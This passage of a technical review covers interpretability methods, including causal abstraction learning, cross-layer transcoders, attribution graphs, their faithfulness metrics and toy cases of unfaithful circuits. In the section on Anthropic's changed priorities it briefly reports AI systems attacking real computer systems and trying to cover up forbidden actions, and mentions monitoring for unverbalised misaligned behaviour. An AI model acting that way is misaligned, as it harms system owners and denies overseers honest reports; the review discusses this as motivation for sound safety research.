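They then applied the method to five small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6 among the numbers below one million. Each had three layers of 32 neurons and was almost perfectly accurate. The data were the activations of all 96 neurons on 200,000 numbers, plus 48,000 runs in which they set one neuron to a value it takes on another input.

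They compared the learned factors with four expected concepts: divisibility by 2, 3 and 6, and the sum of the number's digits. They used divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls. The expected concepts averaged 0.72 and the controls 0.07 on a measure of nonlinear dependence that runs from 0 to 1.

The scores for individual concepts are less impressive. The best match for each concept scored 0.88 for divisibility by 2, 0.55 for divisibility by 6, 0.32 for divisibility by 3 and 0.16 for the digit sum. The three highest average only 0.58, so it is unclear how matching three factors to these concepts produced 0.72. Divisibility by 5, a control, scored 0.14, almost as much as the digit sum, possibly because the last digit determines divisibility by both 2 and 5, so a factor with information about the last digit could match both.

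The expected concepts also overlap. Every multiple of 6 is even, so divisibility by 6 correlates at about 0.45 with divisibility by 2. One learned factor had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. If it carried no other relevant information, we would expect its correlation with divisibility by 6 to be about 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. The best measured correlation with divisibility by 6 was 0.37. The nonlinear score of 0.55 is higher than evenness alone would give, so the factors probably contain something more, but the clear finding is that the method recovered evenness. A stronger control would be to check how well the best single neuron out of the 96 matches each concept.

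A low score is hard to interpret because nobody knows how these networks solve the task. Saulus and colleagues point out that a network might use a shortcut that works only for numbers below a million, and a correct factor would then match none of the expected concepts.

They also didn't test whether changing a factor steers the network's output, which they describe as the main hope for such methods. Overlapping factors could make this difficult. In the seven-neuron example, forcing Z₁ to a constant means fixing both X₁ and X₂, but X₂ also feeds Z₂. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, prove more generally that if both models and the map between them are linear, and it must be possible to set every high-level variable independently, then no low-level variable can help define two of them. A researcher could get around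 this by adjusting the anchor X₁ separately for each input, which changes Z₁ without affecting Z₂. The experiments don't show how well that would work with learned factors.

### What earlier methods require

Massidda and colleagues also developed a discovery method, Abs-LiNGAM. It needs many observations of the low-level variables and a small set of observations that also include the high-level variables. It uses the small set to fit a linear map from the low level to the high level, then applies the map to the remaining data. A standard causal discovery algorithm finds the high-level graph from the converted data. This graph rules out many arrows between low-level variables, which speeds up the search for the low-level graph.

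The method assumes linear relationships, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. In simulations, it worked well once there were about as many paired samples as low-level variables. For a network with 10,000 neurons, that would mean measuring the high-level variables on roughly 10,000 inputs. The method doesn't require a proposed graph, but someone has to know what the high-level variables are, so the paired samples act much like concept labels. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) learns maps with varying amounts of prior information about the abstraction, but Saulus and colleagues note that it also needs data from both levels.

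*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) requires the researcher to specify only one high-level variable, the target to be explained. The method looks for a few independent causes of the target, each a weighted sum of low-level variables. It learns from shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable without cutting it off from its parents. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y where every effect has strength 1, the state map uses only X₃, because X₁ and X₂ affect Y only through X₃. The intervention map gives equal weight to X₁, X₂ and X₃, because shifting any of them by a given amount changes Y equally.

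The solution with a single cause is provably unique, apart from its scale, if the low-level model is linear with Gaussian noise, the target doesn't influence its candidate causes, and the interventions cover every candidate cause. In a simulation of four masses connected by springs, with the speed of the centre of mass along a diagonal as the target, the method found horizontal and vertical motion as two separate causes. It also weighted pushes on each mass in proportion to how heavy it was, which matches the physics. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear models and uses it to explain the behaviour of trained agents.

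Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, drop the target as well. They find that without it, many high-level models, some of them trivial, are usually consistent with the same low-level model. They choose the one that captures the most variation in the low-level variables, much as principal component analysis does. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on favoring large variation, and a small signal in a network can affect its output more than a large one.

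| Method | What someone must supply | Form of the models | Can high-level variables share neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massidda and colleagues | Paired measurements at both levels | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | No |
| Kekić and colleagues | A target, and shifts of every candidate cause | Linear, with Gaussian noise for the proof | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Low-level data and a preference for large variation | Linear, with shift interventions | No |
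| Saulus and colleagues | Activations and the number of factors | Linear or nonlinear, with anchors | Yes |

A causal model can also be recovered in part. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (2025) considers pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention that may change several hidden variables at once. For a given set of possible interventions, it shows how detailed a causal model can be identified from the data. This setting may be more realistic for a large network, where some variables may never change separately.

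### Low rank and anchors in large networks

Saulus and colleagues argue that their assumptions are reasonable for large systems. Networks spread their computations over many neurons, so groups of neurons probably have similar roles, which would make the low-rank assumption plausible. The anchor requirement also seems modest, since each factor needs only one anchor of each kind and the other neurons can mix factors freely. Similarly, some marker genes in biology identify a single cell type.

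The wiring of ordinary networks is a problem for this argument. In the divisibility networks, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The exact matrix for the three hidden layers therefore has a Boolean rank of two, with one factor between each pair of adjacent layers. Both factors have anchors, so by the second theorem this is the only valid factorisation. But it only redescribes the layers, and each factor would have to contain everything that one layer passes to the next. The three-factor graphs must leave out most of the real connections. They might still be good approximations, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out other approximations that are just as good.

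Distributed storage is a problem for anchors too. In the small network described earlier that stores two inputs at a 20° tilt, both hidden units contain some of each input. A factor that recovered either input would have to read both units, so neither factor would have an in-anchor. Rotating the activations first would fix this, but someone would have to find the rotation. Saulus and colleagues prove a partial result under a weaker condition, which requires only one kind of anchor and enough differences between the factors' connections on the other side. They expect a full uniqueness theorem is possible under such conditions but haven't proved one.

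Faithfulness is also doubtful, because a trained network usually has no randomness once its input is fixed. *Factored space models* (2024) points out that when some variables determine others exactly, generally no causal graph satisfies both faithfulness and the Markov property. Suppose X₁ determines X₄, and X₄ influences X₇. Once we know X₁, X₄ adds no information about X₇, so an independence test could wrongly delete the arrow from X₄ to X₇. Setting X₄ to random values would reveal the arrow, so interventions are worth including even though they made little difference on artificial data.

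Even a well-chosen factor may lose information that later neurons use. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of combining two cheap insurance plans into one category, when one plan has 90% of claims approved and the other 10%. The effect of switching someone to "a cheap plan" is then undefined until we say which plan. To handle this, the paper treats the high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones it could mean. A learned factor could have the same problem if several activation patterns give it the same value but affect later neurons differently.

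Finally, a researcher has to choose the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues leave open what happens when that number is wrong. For divisibility by 6, they could guess two or three. Nobody has a comparable guess for a language model, and computing the Boolean rank is intractable in general, even if the exact matrix is known. Larger models also require more computation, because the method learns a label for every pair of a neuron and a factor. With a million neurons and 300,000 factors, the size of Ameisen and colleagues' smallest replacement models, it would have to learn 300 billion labels.

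## Transcoder replacement models measured on trained networks

Replacement models avoid the search that limits Saulus and colleagues' method. They keep the network's layers in order and replace only the MLPs with parts that are easier to interpret, so researchers can build them for language models with billions of weights. No theorem guarantees that these parts are the right ones. The evidence for replacement models comes from measurements, and some of these would give good results even if the replacement model worked quite differently from the network.

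### Sparse features in place of neurons

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately.

An MLP's neurons are the obvious parts to study, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across several neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, later layers can identify it, but a person looking at either neuron alone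 would be confused.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both trained to find such directions, using many features of which only a few are active at a time. Because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, a researcher can replace the MLP with it and trace what one feature contributes to the next.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the output of the MLP there. An encoder E(ℓ) computes the feature activations a(ℓ), and decoders D(k→ℓ) turn the activations of every layer up to ℓ into an estimate of y(ℓ):

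- a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))
- ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

The first sum is the reconstruction error. In the second, dᵢ(ℓ) contains all the decoder weights of feature i in layer ℓ, and the researchers choose λ and c. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds about λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. It includes the length of dᵢ(ℓ) because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and enlarging its decoder weights to compensate.

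The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The extra decoders in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) require a lot of compute. In a 36-layer network, separate transcoders for each layer need 36 decoders, while a CLT needs 36 + 35 + … + 1 = 666. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip.

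Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. On one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT collapsed them all into features in the first layer. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but a CLT can also skip intermediate steps that the network performs.

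### Full and local replacement models

The full replacement model runs the network with each MLP output y(ℓ) replaced by the estimate ŷ(ℓ) and attention computed as usual. An error in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, so the transcoder soon receives activations unlike those in its training data. The researchers measured the 50% agreement on the most likely next token in this demanding test and left out easy prompts, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary text.

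For their explanations of particular prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, which they adjust to fit one prompt. They run the original network on it and record what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and token:

e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

They then add e(ℓ) to the transcoder's output as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the denominators that the network uses to rescale the residual stream. On this prompt, the corrected output is

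ŷ(ℓ) + e(ℓ) = ŷ(ℓ) + y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) = y(ℓ)

Every layer therefore gives exactly the original result, as does the whole replacement model. This would be true of any transcoder, even one that always output zero, since e(ℓ) would then equal y(ℓ). The exact match is therefore no evidence that the replacement model and the network share a mechanism.

The local model can differ from the original network when an intervention changes its inputs. Suppose an MLP squares a single number and the transcoder has learned to double it. On an input of 3, the MLP outputs 9, the transcoder outputs 6, and the error term is 3. With that error term held fixed, the local model is 2x + 3, which is correct at 3. If an intervention raises the input to 4, the MLP outputs 16 and the local model outputs 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and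 diverges from it further away.

### Adding up an attribution graph

With attention and rescaling frozen, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ D_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) E_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, D_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and E_t is the direction that t reads. The sum runs over the layers from s to the one before t. The matrix J carries the signal from layer ℓ to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention.

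Take a residual stream of two numbers and ignore attention, so that J changes nothing. Feature s is in layer 1 and feature t reads at layer 3. For each unit of activation, s writes (0.5, 0) at layer 1 and (0.3, 0.2) at layer 2, and t reads the direction (1, 0.5):

- contribution by way of layer 1: 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5
- contribution by way of layer 2: 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4
- weight from s to t: 0.9

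If s has an activation of 2, the edge is 1.8. Suppose a token contributes 0.9 and an error term contributes −0.3. The input to t is then 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 2.4. If the threshold of t is 1, its activation is also 2.4. Like the output of the local model, this sum is exact because the error term adds whatever the features miss.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output through all paths and keep those that account for about 80% of that influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

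### Replacement and completeness scores

Error terms have no inputs and no interpretation, so the researchers also measure how much of a graph depends on them. They take the absolute value of every edge, then rescale the edges into each node so they add up to 1. In the example, t gets 0.6 of its input from s, 0.3 from the token and 0.1 from the error term. Suppose also that s gets half its input from tokens and half from errors, and that the output gets 0.8 from t and 0.2 from errors.

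The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. Here it is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.48.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The shares are 0.8 for the output, 0.9 for t and 0.5 for s. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.48, the average is 0.77. A path that starts at an error term gets partial credit in the completeness score but none in the replacement score.

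Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a CLT on one prompt, against 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The prompt was "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The researchers plot averages over many prompts but don't state the values. Pruning lowers the scores. On another single prompt, the default pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

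Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, report averages over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They compare rules for deciding which features are active. JumpReLU controls the number of active features only indirectly, through the penalty. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer. Their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest across all layers, so harder layers can have more. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget among all the tokens in a training batch and uses fixed thresholds after training.

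| Rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Unexplained variance differed widely between layers, which the averages don't show. With 10 features per layer, layers 15 to 19 left more than 40% of the variance unexplained, while the last layer left under 4%. Cross-Layer TopK gave about 14 features to layer 16 and fewer than one to layer 36. It reconstructed the first 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK and the last nine worse.

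JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error terms. A higher replacement score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate replacement model. Because the scores use absolute values, contributions of +5 and −5 count as much as two contributions of +5, even though they cancel. Neither score involves changing the original network.

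### Perturbing the original network

Researchers can only find out whether a graph describes the network's own mechanism by changing a feature in the network and checking whether the predicted effects follow. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the prompt "calc: 36+59=" on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, some features compute the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum, and these parallel paths combine to give 95.

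One group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Transcoders need an intermediate step like this because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't detect "the sum is 5" in general. Suppose such a feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active above a threshold. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the total contributions from those two pairs together exceed twice the threshold. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so the feature must also be active on at least one of them, even though they sum to 4 and 6.

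The researchers suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results are stronger evidence that the paths are separate than for the details of how they work.

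These tests are also easier to pass than they look. The researchers keep attention frozen, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and usually change several features at once. They point out that direct effects of one feature on another are then almost guaranteed, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the informative result is whether C also falls.

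In broader tests on the 18-layer model, they removed each feature in the graph in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph predicts fairly well which effects will be large. However, some of the agreement is presumably automatic, and a rank correlation doesn't test the sizes of the effects.

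A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original network, then compare the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For the largest transcoder, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer and the kind of change. Some of this similarity may arise because the residual stream carries the original change forward in both models.

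At a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a prediction with the best possible scale would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The measured error of 0.4 is close to this, so one layer later most of the error comes from the predicted direction of the change. Over more layers, the direction gradually becomes less accurate, but the size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling is the cause. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but predicted the effects of interventions less accurately, with slightly worse directions and much worse sizes.

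### Features that back each other up

A feature can matter even if removing it alone has no effect. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested open CLTs for two small language models on tasks such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. When they replaced features one at a time, an average of only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. These counts presumably depend on a cut-off, since an effect of exactly zero is unlikely in a network that uses continuous numbers. Chen and colleagues attribute the low counts to redundant features and to other parts of the model compensating.

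They measure how much two features depend on each other with

synergy = M(both) − M(first alone) − M(second alone)

where M is how much of the network's behaviour the features restore. In the two-line network from the first section, which outputs "A or B", either variable alone restores the output of 1 and so do both together, so the synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Removing just one has no effect. Chen and colleagues found a milder version in Llama, where a feature for words starting with "J" and one for "Jacob" had a synergy of −0.375. The "J" feature had a positive synergy of 0.156 with a feature for given names.

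Even with this redundancy, not every active feature matters. On the name task, 100 features chosen with gradients preserved the output about as well as 4,000 chosen at random from those active on the prompt. But with 200 chosen features per prompt, the circuit still recovered only 43% of Llama's preference for the right name and 55% of Gemma's.

Backups complicate the perturbation tests. Removing a feature may have no effect because the graph is wrong or because a backup has taken over. Removing features in groups can distinguish these possibilities, but researchers must then decide which features belong together.

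### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention makes the sums possible but removes part of the explanation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that token because it followed the first "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the label of the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

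One way to fill this gap is to learn features for attention as well. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, sets out to replace every MLP and attention component of GPT-2. One transcoder learns features for the token doing the looking (the query) and another for the token it might look at (the key). The attention score before normalisation is

score = q̂ · k̂ / 8

where q̂ and k̂ are weighted sums of the active features. Multiplying out the sums divides most of the score among pairs of features, which could show that "Aunt" on one side matched "came after Aunt" on the other. It also creates many pairs. With 15 active features on each side, there are 225 for every pair of tokens in every attention head, the kind of growth that Ameisen and colleagues warn about.

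Error terms can hide the mechanism researchers want to find even when attention isn't the problem. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data, and safety researchers often want to explain how a model behaves on unusual inputs.

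The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. An explanation of a confident answer about Michael Jordan should include that suppression, but the suppressed features have zero activation and so don't appear. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works when someone already suspects what is missing, so it loses some of the advantage of an unsupervised method.

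Researchers still have to group related features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The transcoder had split "say during" into features for narrower contexts, and larger transcoders tended to split it further. Two people could group the same features differently and reach different explanations.

Combining graphs from many prompts into one general circuit is harder still. The weights between features are available without any prompt, but many large ones connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

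adjusted weight = weight × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over many texts. If feature s reliably suppresses feature t, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero. The filter therefore removes this suppression, which the single-prompt graphs also don't show.

### Neurons as an alternative

All of this assumes that learned features are better units than the network's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests that assumption by treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and keeping only the strongest units on each token, typically around 50 or 64. This turns the original MLP into a sparse layer without learning any new features.

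The sparsified MLP of Gemma 3 4B predicted poorly on its own. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to correct its output, its predictions were closer to the original network's than a transcoder's were, and they found the same pattern in other models. Its reconstruction error remained much higher than the transcoder's. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly to match the network's predictions, while ordinary transcoder training aims only at reconstruction and sparsity, so some of the advantage may come from the training objective.

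They also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the features but 58% to 83% of the activations.

The remaining features depend heavily on the random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in these weights and looked for features that appeared in both. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and these accounted for 14% of activations. For comparison, the original layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative sides separately. Nearly half of the matched features were neuron features, and in the smallest transcoders more than three-quarters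 were. Reconstruction and sparsity therefore don't determine a unique set of features. Saulus and colleagues' anchors are meant to solve this identifiability problem.

Another test compares how the transcoder and the MLP respond to very small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in direction, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and its other features scored about 0.05. The 0.3 is much lower than the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found, but the two tests used different models and methods, and this one excludes the residual stream around the MLP.

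In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of certain neuron features in one layer cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, so at least some of those features affect the network's output.

Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. They are better at isolating particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while this almost never happened with individual neurons. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also responded to other things, while the transcoder had features specifically for red. Attribution graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than those from one family of transcoders, though not lower than those from another.

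These results mostly concern transcoders for single layers. In two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), features that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the network's computation. But the correlation isn't conclusive, because a feature that correctly summarised computation across several layers would also not resemble any single neuron. Their comparison of transcoders with the MLP's own computation also covered only very small changes to the input.

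Cammarata goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that a network's neurons are already the parts of it that people can understand. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, are easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are after a few architectural changes, with the same size and training data. If that holds for language models, researchers would have less need for learned features, but would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

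### A change of priorities at Anthropic

The Anthropic team that developed CLTs has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.).

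Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions.

This is a decision about where to spend effort, and it doesn't show that replacement models are unfaithful. But the new work can succeed by a different standard, because a monitor can be useful just by reliably flagging bad behaviour, whereas an attribution graph has to get the intermediate steps right.

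## Controlled comparisons where the mechanism is known or specified

Nobody knows the full mechanism behind a trained language model's behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a method has explained that behaviour correctly. Researchers can create a network with a known mechanism by setting a small network's weights by hand, or by training a network to use a mechanism they have chosen. They can then compare the method's explanation with the known mechanism. This can expose errors that ordinary tests miss, because an explanation can match every output and every recorded activation and still get the causes wrong.

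### A two-step computation explained in one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) starts with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons and the second has one:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
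- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
- i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Neurons e and f cover the two ways a and b can differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. The output i is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream, so a researcher can change one without disturbing the others.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. The CLT had learned a lookup table made up of eight first-layer features. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the correct values for both layers at once. The other four detect a pair that doesn't differ and cancel the corresponding values.

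The CLT's graph incorrectly predicts the effect of an intervention on e. If the inputs are a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If a researcher forces e to 0 between the two layers, i becomes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. In the CLT's graph, one feature reads the four inputs and writes to e, g and i directly. The graph predicts that i will stay at 1 because it has no path from e to i.

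The replacement's outputs match the network's, and its reconstruction error is zero, on every input the network was built for. Error terms would have nothing to correct, so the replacement and completeness scores would also be perfect. The mistake can be detected only by intervening on an intermediate value. The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders, which can write only to their own layer, and these kept both steps. The second-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was true.

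### Matching every layer is not enough

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) suggests that such errors should be limited because a transcoder has to predict the network's real activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. In the XOR example, however, the CLT produces the right values at both layers but still gets the mechanism wrong, because it computes i directly from the original inputs instead of from e, f, g and h.

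Olah's example shows that a transcoder can misrepresent a network's computation even within a single layer. The network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these features. Olah then made the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs p, although the network has no special mechanism for p.

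Suppose this feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three coordinates. At p, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the network's output changes to 1.1, 1 and 1, but the feature gives 1.1 for all three. The transcoder therefore misrepresents which inputs each output depends on, even though its output at p is correct.

The true and imitated layers therefore have different Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, and the memorised feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Comparing the full tables in a large network would take too much computation, so the penalty compares the effects of small changes in random directions. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is the right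 goal, because superposition probably adds clutter to the real Jacobian.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sums of a few known vectors. A transcoder recovered those vectors better than a sparse autoencoder trained on the same outputs. Its features were on average 52.6% more similar to the true vectors, and its final error was 3.8 times lower. The test favours the transcoder, since the network already computes in the sparse form that a transcoder assumes.

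### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

CLT training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and has no term for preserving intermediate steps. The form of the penalty also encourages skipping steps. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, explains that the penalty on a feature depends on the length of all its decoder weights joined into one vector. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4.

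The tanh lowers the penalty on the shortcut even further. Suppose the feature's activation and the scaling constant are both 1. The penalty is then tanh(1) = 0.76 for writing to one layer and tanh(√2) = 0.89 for writing to two. The second layer adds only 0.13, whereas a second feature would add 0.76. A TopK rule doesn't penalize decoder weights. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues use, a longer joined vector even makes a feature more likely to be among those the CLT keeps.

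The penalty depends on how many features are active on each input, not on how many the CLT has altogether. A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, but a shortcut can still incur a small penalty if few of its features are active at once. For example, a lookup table with thousands of entries incurs little penalty if only one or two apply at a time. In the XOR example, a single feature is active whenever the answer is true, while an explanation with both steps would need at least one active feature in each layer.

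The researchers acknowledge that a lookup table is unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, which might force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps.

### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs do take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. The researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which were trained jointly on the same data, the number was similar across layers.

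They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the predicted token, whereas with a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. Different teams trained the two sets of transcoders, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

Zhuo and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their CLT favoured the middle layers but also used about 14 features per token in the third layer, which is easy to reconstruct. They consider this consistent with the idea that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty.

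An early concentration of features isn't necessarily an error. When several layers build up a feature together, CLTs are meant to record it only once, and they naturally record it where it first appears. To distinguish this from a skipped step, the XOR paper suggests blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only reinforces the same feature, but fail if that layer turns it into something new.

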